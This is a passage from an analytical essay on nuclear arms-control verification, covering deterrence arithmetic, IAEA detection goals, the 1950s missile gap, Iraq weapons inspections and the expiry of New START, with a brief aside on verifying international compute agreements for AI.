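which means that d must be greater than G / (G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, the detection probability must exceed 50 per cent. If the loss is four times the gain, 20 per cent is enough. The 40 per cent chance of finding a small violation under New START would deter a state that stood to lose more than one and a half times what it hoped to gain.

The loss, L, depends largely on what the other government would do after a discovery. If it would do nothing, L is close to zero and even excellent monitoring deters almost nobody.

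Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, works out a fuller version of this condition for a treaty limiting the size of nuclear tests. The inspecting state sets a threshold and accuses its partner of cheating whenever a test appears to exceed it. Some accusations will be false. These weaken deterrence, because a state that expects to be accused even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. Weissenberger assumes that a false accusation is worse for the accused state than a correct one, since a violator keeps some of the benefit of its violation.

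Suppose a rival gains 4 from an undetected violation, loses 4 from a detected one, and loses 6 from a false accusation. Without false alarms, it complies if the detection probability is above 50 per cent. If 20 per cent of its legal tests lead to accusations, it loses 1.2 on average by complying, and the detection probability must be above 65 per cent. Lowering the threshold for an accusation to catch more violations can therefore backfire if it produces too many false alarms.

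Weissenberger also allows for states that would comply without any monitoring and states that no available system would deter. Monitoring a state that would comply anyway produces only false alarms. The inspecting state usually does not know what kind of rival it has, so the best design depends on its estimate of the chance that monitoring can change the rival's behaviour. If monitoring does make the rival comply, the inspecting state will be tempted to stop looking. That would restore the rival's reason to cheat, so the inspecting state has to commit to its system in advance.

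Governments cannot reliably estimate G and L, and these models are more useful for showing what deterrence depends on than for predicting whether it will work. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" in its 2022 safeguards glossary, but it expects deterrence to increase as the agency becomes better able to detect violations.

### Detection in time

Detecting a violation late may be of little use. If the rival has already gained a military advantage, it can threaten or attack before the other side recovers, and it may have little to fear from a protest. The d in the deterrence condition should therefore be the probability of detecting the violation in time to respond.

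Suppose a secret build-up takes a year to become useful, and monitoring has a 10 per cent chance of revealing it in any given month. The chance of discovery within the year is 72 per cent. But if the other side needs six months to respond, only a discovery in the first six months will help, and the chance of that is 47 per cent. If the violator would gain as much from succeeding as it would lose from being discovered in time, the monitoring falls just short of deterring it. A rival that could finish in three months would face a 27 per cent chance of discovery within that time, and even the earliest discovery would come too late for a six-month response.

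States can also gain time without better sensors. A treaty can slow a violator down, as New START did by limiting non-deployed launchers, which reduced the number ready for rapid deployment. A state can also prepare to respond faster, which was part of the purpose of McNamara's extra Minuteman production capacity in 1961. During the debate over New START, Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, wrote that the Pentagon could answer Russian cheating by putting submarines and bombers on higher alert and arming them with extra warheads, according to Fox News (2015). Loading stored warheads takes much less time than building missiles, so the United States could accept somewhat later warning.

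### The IAEA's goals

The IAEA has turned similar reasoning into official targets. Its inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting civilian nuclear material to make them. Its 2022 glossary defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Inspectors try to detect the loss of a significant quantity, not to account for every gram.

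Inspectors also try to detect diverted nuclear material before a state could make a bomb from it. The IAEA glossary estimates how long a state would need to turn each kind of material into metal bomb components, and its 2001 edition sets detection goals that roughly follow these times.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
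| Pure compounds of these materials, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are cautious because they are based on a state that already has every plant it needs, has tested its methods and has built the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. Even so, a state that began with plutonium metal could finish the components between two monthly inspections, so the goals leave the least margin for the most dangerous material. The 2001 glossary allows longer detection times for states where the IAEA has concluded that there are no undeclared nuclear materials or activities. A state without a secret conversion plant would need longer to use what it diverted.

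To decide how many items to check, the IAEA uses a close relative of the inspection formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)),

rounded up to a whole number. N is the number of items, β is the acceptable chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of items a state would have to empty to obtain a significant quantity. If a store holds 100 containers with 1 kilogram of plutonium in each, a state must empty eight of them to obtain 8 kilograms. The IAEA commonly works with detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 per cent, for which its inspectors would have to check 3, 9 and 26 containers.

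A state might instead take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 80 containers. Almost any sample would then include some of those containers, but the inspectors would need precise measurements to notice the loss. The IAEA therefore divides its samples among methods suited to large, partial and very slight shortfalls. It also generally accepts only a small chance of a false alarm, such as 1 per cent, in its statistical tests.

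### The least watched route

The inspection formula treats violations as randomly scattered among the items on the list, but a real violator would hide them where discovery was least likely. If inspectors would detect 90 per cent of violations at declared bases but only 20 per cent at secret ones, a violator would use a secret base, and raising detection at declared bases to 99 per cent would make little difference. If the rival would keep the 800 missiles that the planner fears at secret bases, a clean result lowers their probability only from 10 per cent to about 8, and the planner still orders 800.

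Krass thought it self-evident that no state would knowingly let foreigners discover a violation on its territory. Inspectors should therefore expect few violations where the host knows they can look. New START's inspectors could not check submarines at sea. They could cancel an inspection of a submarine base without it counting towards their quota only if less than 30 per cent of the base's deployed missiles were present.

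Iraq exploited this kind of weakness in the older IAEA safeguards, which concentrated on declared facilities. Baker notes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, and that this led governments to strengthen the system considerably. In 1993 the IAEA began working on ways to verify that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model agreement giving inspectors wider access. Its analysts now map each plausible way a state could acquire material for a bomb, without judging whether the state intends to do so. For example, a state could divert spent fuel from a declared store, secretly extract the plutonium at a declared plant and turn it into metal at a secret site. If inspectors had an independent 20 per cent chance of detecting each step, they would have a 49 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

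Closely monitoring the easiest route still has some value, because the alternatives may be slower or more expensive. A slower route gives monitors more time to find the violation. The violator also may not know which route is least watched. Krass observed that uncertainty about the monitors' capabilities adds to deterrence, which is one reason governments keep some of their methods secret.

Similar gaps could arise in agreements on AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that declared uses of large amounts of compute follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Monitoring devices attached to chips in known data centres could help a great deal with declared uses, but they would not reveal a data centre unknown to inspectors. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence could provide evidence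 about both, although the paper describes the effectiveness of all three as unclear.

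## What did planners do when they gained sight of a rival, and when they lost it?

If states arm because they fear what they cannot see, planners should order fewer weapons after they gain sight of a rival and more after they lose it. American planners gained a view of Soviet missiles between 1956 and 1961. They lost most of their view of Iraq's weapons programmes in 1998 and regained part of it in late 2002. Since 2020 they have lost the close view of Russian nuclear forces that treaties gave them. None of these cases isolates the effect of seeing more or less of a rival, because other events could also have changed what planners ordered, including the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

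### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and used the same kind of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. American analysts therefore knew that the missile worked, but not how many the Soviet Union would build, how quickly, or where it would put them. In December 1957 a National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed judgement of the American intelligence agencies, stated that the programme had an extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis. Analysts argued over this judgement for several years, a dispute that a CIA essay (1975) attributes to a major gap in information.

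Analysts filled the gap by assuming that Soviet leaders wanted a large missile force soon and estimating how many missiles Soviet industry could produce. Over the next four years, the estimates fell substantially.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 missiles by mid-1959 at the latest, and 500 two or three years after the first ones |
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
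| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers in mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 50–200 launchers in mid-1961, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers already working |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers already working |

Even the last figure was too high. The Soviet Union had four launchers at its one operational base, near Plesetsk, and a couple more at its test range. Its first ICBM was huge and took hours to prepare for launch, so Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better design.

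The estimates first came down because expected evidence did not appear. American radars and listening posts picked up few test flights in 1958, and nobody found a missile base. The February 1960 figures come from the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. By August 1960, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, analysts had reviewed all the evidence on Soviet production and deployment again but still could not agree. The Army and Navy preferred the lowest of three possible programmes and the Air Force the highest, although they all had the same intelligence.

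Much of that intelligence came from the U-2, an aircraft that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters. From 1956 its pilots photographed Soviet airfields and showed that there were far fewer long-range bombers than the Air Force had feared. In 1957 they found the missile test range at Tyuratam. But President Eisenhower approved only about two dozen flights over the Soviet Union in four years, because each one risked a crisis, and the pilots saw only part of the country. The Soviet missiles were so large that they had to travel by rail, so the pilots followed railway lines, but they found no operational bases. Some analysts concluded that there were hardly any to find, while Air Force intelligence thought there were a great many in places not yet photographed. The dispute was still unresolved when the flights ended, after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

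CORONA satellites took over that summer. They photographed the ground on film and dropped the film in capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air. After a dozen failures, the first successful mission covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. But the early satellites were unreliable, and clouds often hid the ground, as Gresham notes in a popular history. In June 1961, the CIA's estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* still allowed for up to 100 launchers. Several better missions followed over the summer of 1961.

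The new photographs led to what the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) calls a "sharp downward revision" of Soviet ICBM strength. Another text of this September estimate, the Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, explains that analysts had positively identified long-range missile bases for the first time and had learned their layout. This knowledge was probably as valuable as the wider coverage. Once analysts could recognise a base, they were much less likely to miss a large force, and photographs showing no bases became good evidence that no such force existed.

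They still had only a partial view. Analysts acknowledged significant gaps in the estimate, and Air Force intelligence dissented, putting the current force at about 50 launchers. According to the CIA essay, spies and intercepted communications helped settle the matter, along with photographs. Less reassuringly, the same evidence strongly supported the existing, much higher estimate of Soviet medium-range missiles, which could reach Western Europe.

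### Why the American build-up continued

The September estimate did not lead American planners to cut their orders, though it should have reassured them. Three days before it appeared, General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, had submitted his recommendations on long-range nuclear forces for 1963 to 1967, according to the Office of the Historian's *September 1961*. McNamara's draft memorandum to Kennedy that month still recommended enough ICBMs to match the Air Force's forecast of about 850 Soviet ones in mid-1964.

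Satellite photographs lowered the estimate of how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961, but McNamara was planning for 1964, and the photographs did not show how fast the force would grow. To go from 25 missiles to 850 by mid-1964, the Soviet Union would have had to add about 25 a month. McNamara could hardly rule that out, because he was preparing American factories to build more than 60 Minuteman missiles a month.

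Growth turned out to be much slower. A later estimate, published by the Office of the Historian, projected 205 to 235 Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1964, near the bottom of McNamara's forecast, and 250 to 350 a year later. By then satellites could find silos still under construction, which gave the United States more warning of any surge. McNamara could have used this warning to reduce the programme, but in late 1964 he fixed the Minuteman force at 1,000, fewer than the Air Force wanted and more than he had recommended in 1961.

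Fear of a hidden Soviet force cannot fully explain a number that high. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on closing the missile gap, and Congress and the Air Force would have resisted a reduction. American leaders also valued a clear nuclear lead during the Berlin crisis, when the Wall went up in August 1961. Planners had a long list of Soviet targets, and satellites tended to lengthen it by revealing more airfields and missile sites. Many officials thought a surplus of missiles was useful, whereas the planning rule treats it as a cost.

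Speaking informally in Nashville in March 1967, President Lyndon Johnson said that satellite photography alone would have justified spending ten times what the country had spent on space, because it had revealed how many missiles the enemy had. He said that earlier guesses had been far off, and that the United States had built things it did not need and had been "harboring fears we didn't need to harbor."

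Johnson's remark best fits the late 1950s, when the government hurried its first missiles into service and kept bombers on costly alert. It fits the Minuteman programme less well, because most of those missiles came after the September estimate. Johnson also spoke just as the Soviet Union began to add ICBMs faster than American forecasters expected, and within a few years it had more than the United States.

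The missile gap is therefore good evidence that ignorance of a rival's forces leads planners to overestimate them, and that even patchy photographs can lower the estimates. It is weaker evidence that better estimates lead planners to build smaller forces of their own. The satellites probably helped McNamara refuse the largest requests, since the Air Force could no longer point to a Soviet lead, but nobody can know how many missiles he would have bought without the satellites.

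### Iraq after the inspectors left

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. UN inspectors destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons, and the IAEA dismantled the nuclear programme. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for obstructing them. Iraq then kept them out for nearly four years.

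When the inspectors left Iraq, they knew that they had removed most of what it had declared or they had found. They also knew that Iraq's records did not account for some chemical munitions and some of the material for growing bacteria. They had reason to be suspicious, because Iraq had denied having a biological weapons programme until 1995 and then admitted that it had produced anthrax and other agents.

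American analysts assumed that Iraq had kept whatever it could not account for and would start making more. In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, they presented this assumption as a finding. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, probably including 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical agents, and that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed about the nuclear programme. The analysts also conceded that they lacked specific information on many key parts of Iraq's programmes. According to a 2004 Senate inquiry, the intelligence agencies had no human sources of their own inside Iraq reporting on these programmes after 1998.

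In his worst-case planning, McNamara planned for a Soviet force much larger than the one he expected. In 2002, by contrast, the analysts presented the alarming case about Iraq as the most likely one. A planner who separates the worst case from the expected case can notice when the worst case becomes less likely, but the Iraq estimate made that difficult.

A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported on the failure in 2005. It found that analysts had started with a strong belief that Iraq was hiding weapons and had taken the lack of direct evidence as a sign of how well Iraq hid them. The commission also described an error caused by increased surveillance. In 2002 American satellites began to photograph suspected chemical sites far more often. Analysts saw more suspicious truck movements and concluded that Iraq had stepped up its activity, but much of the apparent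 increase came from the extra photographs.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, searched the country. Its 2004 report concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to resume work once the UN lifted its sanctions, but Iraq had no stockpiles of the kind the 2002 estimate described.

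Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had little to hide. Saddam told the FBI agent who questioned him in 2004 that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept the inspectors out. Iraqi officials also suspected inspectors of spying for Washington, with some reason, because American intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services.

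The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who has used captured Iraqi records, doubts that Saddam was deliberately bluffing. In a 2020 article in *International Security*, she argues that the regime had to choose between admitting past lies, which would bring more suspicion and perhaps punishment, and continuing to hide them. It had secretly destroyed many weapons in 1991 without keeping proper records, so it could not easily prove they were gone. Officials ordered to cooperate were often afraid to reveal too much. Her account explains why Iraq kept looking suspicious even when its leaders wanted sanctions to end. On either account, American analysts correctly judged that Iraq was hiding things but were mistaken about what it was hiding.

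### What the inspectors found on their return

UN inspectors led by Hans Blix returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 under threat of war. By the time they left in March 2003, they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew further than the UN allowed, and supervised the destruction of about 70 of these missiles. They found no stockpile of chemical or biological weapons and no sign that Iraq was making any.

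Inspectors were closer to settling the nuclear question. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 7 March that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. They had also discovered that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were forged. Blix told the same meeting that the remaining disarmament tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", but the invasion began on 20 March.

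Bayes' rule helps explain why the clean inspection results had so little effect in Washington. The table uses invented figures to show the probability an observer should give to Iraq having weapons after inspectors find none, ignoring false alarms.

| Belief before inspections that Iraq has weapons | Belief afterwards if inspectors would find them 50% of the time | Belief afterwards if inspectors would find them 90% of the time |
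|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 9% |
| 95% | 90% | 66% |

Suppose inspectors find nothing. An observer who started out thinking there was a 50 per cent chance that there was something to find, and who thinks the inspectors are good, will be largely reassured. An observer who started at 95 per cent and gives the inspectors only an even chance of finding it will barely change their mind. American officials were close to the second observer. Because they took it for granted that there was something to find, three months of finding nothing could even make them think less of the inspectors.

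The stakes also looked different after the attacks of September 2001. In October 2002 President George W. Bush warned that the final proof of an Iraqi bomb might come as a mushroom cloud, implying that missing a weapon would be far worse than fighting an unnecessary war. An official who believes this will demand near-certainty that no weapon exists, and inspectors could not provide that within months in a country the size of Iraq.

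But France and Germany saw the inspectors' results too, and their intelligence services also suspected Iraq had kept some weapons. Both governments wanted the inspections to continue because they thought Iraq could do little harm while inspectors were there. The American government also wanted to remove Saddam, which had been official policy since 1998, and the minutes of a British cabinet-level meeting in July 2002 record that military action was by then seen in Washington as inevitable. If so, even a much better inspection system might have made little difference.

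The years without inspectors in Iraq support the claim that planners assume threats where they lack information, although Iraq's past deception made this easier to do than in most cases. The inspections of 2002 and 2003 support the claim that partial verification can uncover the truth, at least about a nuclear programme, which needs large equipment and leaves traces. They also show that accurate findings may change nothing if a government was nearly certain from the start or wants something the findings cannot provide.

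### New START loses its inspectors

The first START treaty expired on 5 December 2009 and New START took effect only in February 2011, so for fourteen months the United States and Russia could not inspect each other's forces. In June 2010 General Chilton told senators that without a new treaty the United States would have "no insight into what they're doing", according to the Arms Control Association's *The Case for New START* (2010). He was exaggerating, because American satellites were still working.

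Chilton (2010) was more careful in his written statement a month later. He predicted a return to worst-case analyses and warned that the United States would "rapidly lose some" of its insight, and that modernising its forces would become more complicated and expensive. He did not say how many more weapons planners would request. The State Department seemed less worried about what Russia might do unseen, since it told Congress that cheating would bring Moscow little benefit (The Washington Times, 2010).

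His warning was not really tested until the inspections stopped again. The two countries paused them in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never properly restarted them (Grajewski, 2026, *Nuclear breakdown*). By 2022 Russia was blocking American attempts to inspect its bases, and in February 2023 President Putin suspended Russian participation in the treaty. The following month Russia stopped sharing data about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*), and the United States later withheld its own data in response. Over the treaty's lifetime the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their weapons (NPR, 2026, *For the first time in decades, the U.S. and Russia have no*).

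Both governments said they would still keep to the limits. American planners thus lost their close view of Russian forces three years before the limits ended, or six years before if one counts from the last regular inspections. Neither side is known to have built far beyond the limits in that time, although Russia may have exceeded them slightly in 2024. Satellites continued to show missiles and bombers, and each side still had the other's public promise.

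### Since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump rejected the idea, called the treaty poorly negotiated and said he wanted a new one that would include China. Six days after the treaty expired, Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Each side now has to rely on its own intelligence to check the other's compliance (Höller 2026, *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says*).

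There were some signs of restraint in the first weeks. The two countries agreed to restore high-level military contacts that had lapsed in 2021, according to CBS News' *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons* (2026). In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked.

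The talks did not produce a new agreement. In July the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, accused the United States of choosing an arms race after it refused to observe the limits voluntarily (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026). Later that month Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said the United States was not yet talking about a direct increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to load stored warheads onto missiles and convert some aircraft back to nuclear use (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026).

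American actions up to then fit that description fairly well. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that Congress had funded work to reopen submarine missile tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with New START, and had ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on Minuteman missiles. These steps shorten the time the United States would need to expand its force. When two senior officials previewed the government's nuclear review in August, however, they talked mainly about shorter-range weapons for limited use and did not say whether the deployed strategic force would grow. Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration’s tactical nuclear plans* reports that two senators were still asking the Pentagon for details of the review in late November.

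Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). On 5 December Lavrov questioned whether returning to the old nuclear agreements with the United States would be useful. He said Russia had to take account of French plans to extend nuclear deterrence to other European countries and could not ignore the British and French arsenals, Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026) reports.

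Neither government has announced that it has exceeded the old limits. Mail.ru's *США раскрыли данные о своем ядерном арсенале* (2026) reports that the Federation of American Scientists estimated in early 2026 that the United States had about 400 warheads on land-based missiles and 970 on submarines, and that its total stockpile had not changed in a year. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, so adding the 60 or so American nuclear bombers to these 1,370 missile warheads would give about 1,430, still below the old limit of 1,550. In November, El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* (2026) put each country's deployed warheads at roughly 1,800, but that figure includes all the weapons stored at bomber bases, so it does not show that either country has exceeded the limit.

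### Korda and Grajewski on what comes next

Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told Fox News (2026) that each side had designed its modernisation programme on the assumption that the other would stay within the treaty's limits, and that with the treaty ending, both would revise their programmes for a less certain future. He estimates that either country could load extra warheads onto its whole force in about two years, at considerable expense, and might roughly double its deployed arsenal. His colleague Mackenzie Knight-Boyle says in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires* that she fears both will return to worst-case planning and add hundreds of warheads because each suspects the other is doing so.

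Grajewski, a nuclear policy specialist at Sciences Po in Paris, thinks a large race is unlikely because Russia lacks the capacity for one. Russia can produce plenty of warheads, but it struggles to build the missiles, submarines and bombers to carry them. The new Sarmat missile was due to enter service in 2018, but one exploded in its silo in 2024 and another test failed in 2025. The Votkinsk factory makes both Yars ICBMs and the shorter-range Iskander missiles that Russia fires at Ukraine. It has raised Iskander production from about 72 a year to an estimated 500 to 600, and the two missiles compete for the same fuel-mixing equipment and casings. Grajewski expects Russia to stay near the old limits for now and to focus on weapons that New START never covered.

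Korda and Grajewski disagree less than they first appear to. Korda also says that a rapid race would not serve Russia's interests while its modernisation is going badly and the war in Ukraine takes up its industrial capacity. Grajewski accepts that adding warheads is Russia's easiest option. A Yars missile can carry up to six warheads, by Western estimates, but usually carried three or four under New START. She calculates that putting two more warheads on half of Russia's deployed missiles would add over 500. This would require no new launchers or visible changes to Russia's bases.

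Inspectors could have caught this kind of change, but satellites probably cannot. If half the missiles carried extra warheads, ten random inspections would have a 99.9 per cent chance of revealing at least one, provided that inspectors could reach the missiles. Suppose an American planner sees a 10 per cent chance that Russia has added 500 warheads. Ten clean inspections would cut that chance to about one in 10,000. Without inspections it stays at 10 per cent, and a planner who thinks having one warhead too few is 19 times as harmful as having one too many will prepare for the extra 500. Russia's shortage of missiles still limits how many warheads the planner has to plan for.

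Whether American planners think this way depends on how much they fear a shortfall. Much of the American deterrent is on submarines that Russia cannot find, and these would survive an attack even if Russia had 500 more warheads. A ratio of 5 to 1 may therefore be more realistic than 19 to 1, and at that ratio a 10 per cent risk would not justify any extra weapons. This may be one reason the loss of inspections in 2020 had little visible effect on the size of American forces. A lack of spare capacity is another. The United States cannot yet produce even 30 plutonium cores for warheads a year, as the analyst Ankit Panda points out, though it could deploy many of the warheads it has in storage.

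Chilton's warning has therefore come true only in part. Congress has ordered plans for more warheads and paid for more missile tubes, the sort of hedges he expected to become more expensive. But these measures followed the loss of both inspections and limits, and the United States would probably have considered some of them because of China even with New START in full operation.

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads and is producing more. The Pentagon expects over 1,000 by 2030. American supporters of a larger US force usually cite both this growth and Russia. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026) calls for about 2,400 deployed warheads to deter several nuclear-armed adversaries. China has never accepted limits or allowed American inspectors to count its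 warheads. Satellites show its new silo fields, but the size of the future force depends on how quickly China fills them. On that question, American planners are in much the same position as McNamara was in 1961. El Cronista notes that China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, by SIPRI's estimate, and would have to build them several times faster to reach 1,000 by 2030.

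## How much verification has been treated as enough?

American and Russian negotiators settled on New START's ten warhead inspections a year by bargaining, and governments had bargained over similar numbers since the early years of arms control. In the test-ban talks of early 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year at the sites of suspicious tremors, and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. Each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it would accept, and as Daley points out, neither number came from a technical expert.

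Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 tremors in a year look suspicious and one of them is a secret test. Inspecting three at random would find the test 15 per cent of the time, and inspecting seven would find it 35 per cent. If Soviet leaders stood to lose four times as much from exposure as they would gain from the test, a 20 per cent chance of discovery would deter them, so seven inspections would be enough but three would not. If they stood to lose ten times as much, a 9 per cent chance would deter them, and three would be enough. Seismologists could estimate the number of suspicious tremors but could not measure how much Soviet leaders feared exposure.

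Technical evidence still narrowed the argument. The United States had asked for about 20 inspections in 1961 and later lowered that number, partly because new research suggested that fewer Soviet earthquakes would resemble tests. Nancy Gallagher, a historian of the politics of nuclear verification whose work Daley summarises, argues that science limits the range of reasonable answers and that political actors choose within it. One dispute was over how easily a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The method could work, but nobody knew how well it would work in a given kind of rock or what other traces the digging would leave. Opponents of a ban assumed that a cheater would manage it easily, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what the cheater would risk.

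### From "adequate" to "effective"

American officials began calling their standard "adequate" verification during the SALT negotiations. *The politics of verification*, a chapter of Krass's 1985 SIPRI study, recounts that President Nixon used the term in his instructions to the SALT delegation and that Congress wrote it into the law governing the American arms control agency in 1977. The House had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous. The Congressional Research Service (1982) noted that experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty nobody could achieve. They instead rated adequacy on five levels of confidence, from high to very low.

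Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, verification was considered adequate if American intelligence would detect any cheating serious enough to affect the strategic balance in time for the United States to respond. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, told senators that this put the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because cheating too small to detect would bring too little military benefit to justify the political risk, and the United States would detect anything larger in time to act. When a senator questioned whether adequate verification was good enough, Brown replied that it depended on the alternative.

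Officials in the Reagan administration thought this standard was too weak. They believed that Moscow had broken treaty provisions even when it gained no military advantage, and that the United States would suffer politically if it ignored the violations. They therefore asked for "effective" verification, which according to Woolf meant also being able to detect lesser violations that might call for a political response. Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director, also wanted treaties to produce fewer ambiguous situations.

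In practice the two standards were similar, especially when officials wanted the Senate to approve a treaty. Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, gave the best-known version of the test in 1988 while defending the INF Treaty. He considered verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Woolf quotes him as offering senators "not perfect confidence, but high confidence" that the Soviet Union could not keep a militarily meaningful force in the field without a real chance of discovery. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added that monitors should be able to detect patterns of marginal violations.

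Monitors cannot satisfy Nitze's test by themselves, because the government must also deprive the violator of its gain.

### Krass on what the argument was really about

Krass thought that people who argued about verification were often arguing about what nuclear weapons were for. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in SALT I, held that their main purpose was to deter the other side from using its own. If so, a country that can retaliate after any attack can tolerate fairly large shifts in the balance, so its monitors need to find only large violations. Others believed that a lead in weapons helped a state deter or coerce its rivals even when both sides could retaliate. On that view, a modest hidden force could be valuable, and monitors would have to find much smaller violations.

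A proposal to stop producing material for nuclear weapons showed how far apart these views could be. Its supporters considered verification adequate if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production equal to 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years, or 1 per cent a year. Krass calculated that 1 per cent of the stockpile was enough material for at least 1,000 weapons. A yearly addition of that size would hardly upset the balance, but Brown remarked that a president who accepted that many secret Soviet bombs a year as "adequate verification" would probably be on the front page of the *New York Times*.

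Some critics instead objected to small violations because they regarded a treaty as a contract and thought that a government that overlooked minor breaches would lose its credibility when a major one occurred. A few went further and treated the absence of evidence as a reason for suspicion, so no monitoring system could have satisfied them. The analyst Amrom Katz wrote, "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden." Krass answered that this is true by definition, because anything the United States had found was no longer hidden.

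In SIPRI's *Conclusion* to the study, Krass argued that a verification system could survive political tension only if governments judged it by militarily significant violations. He noted that three administrations had reported good Soviet compliance with SALT, but the Reagan administration had rejected the agreements on the same evidence. This strongly suggests that something other than monitoring had changed.

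Krass's argument explains a good deal, but it doesn't fully answer the critics who cared about small breaches, because a minor violation can reveal something about a rival's intentions whatever one believes about nuclear superiority. People can also disagree about which violations are significant under his preferred standard. He accepted this because he wanted the public debate to be about military doctrine.

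How much verification is enough also depends on the size of the arsenals. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that inspection should increase as countries disarm, because ten hidden weapons are far more dangerous when the legal limit is 50 than when it is 5,000. Krass objected that arsenals and demands for verification had both grown since then, which suggests that suspicion drives what governments ask for. But Wiesner's arithmetic still implies that a deep cut needs closer monitoring than a shallow one if the two sides distrust each other equally.

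### McCain's question

Senator John McCain challenged the military standard when General Chilton appeared before the Senate Armed Services Committee on 20 July 2010 (U.S. Strategic Command, *Senate Armed Services Subcommittee*, 2010). McCain read out a State Department judgement that any Russian cheating under New START would have little, if any, effect, and asked whether Chilton agreed. Chilton said he did, as far as his own responsibility for deterrence was concerned, because American submarines and land-based missiles could still retaliate.

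McCain asked, "What's the point in having a treaty?" Chilton replied that cheating would have consequences and that he did care whether the Russians cheated. He had meant only that cheating would not affect America's ability to deter them. McCain asked whether that would still be true if Russia had two or three times as many weapons as the United States. Chilton thought inspectors and other monitors would detect a doubling or tripling of the Russian force, and that Russia would by then have walked away from the treaty.

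McCain said that if minor cheating had so little effect, the country had wasted a lot of time and money on negotiations, and he could see no logic in Chilton's statements. Chilton agreed that cheating did have an effect. When McCain asked whether he therefore disagreed with the State Department, Chilton went back to his narrow point about deterrence and added that the United States would be able to detect any significant cheating. James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, then told McCain that the government would consider any Russian cheating politically significant.

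McCain had left out part of the sentence. In the version The Washington Times obtained, the State Department wrote that cheating would have little effect on America's "assured second-strike capabilities", meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but it did not rule out other effects.

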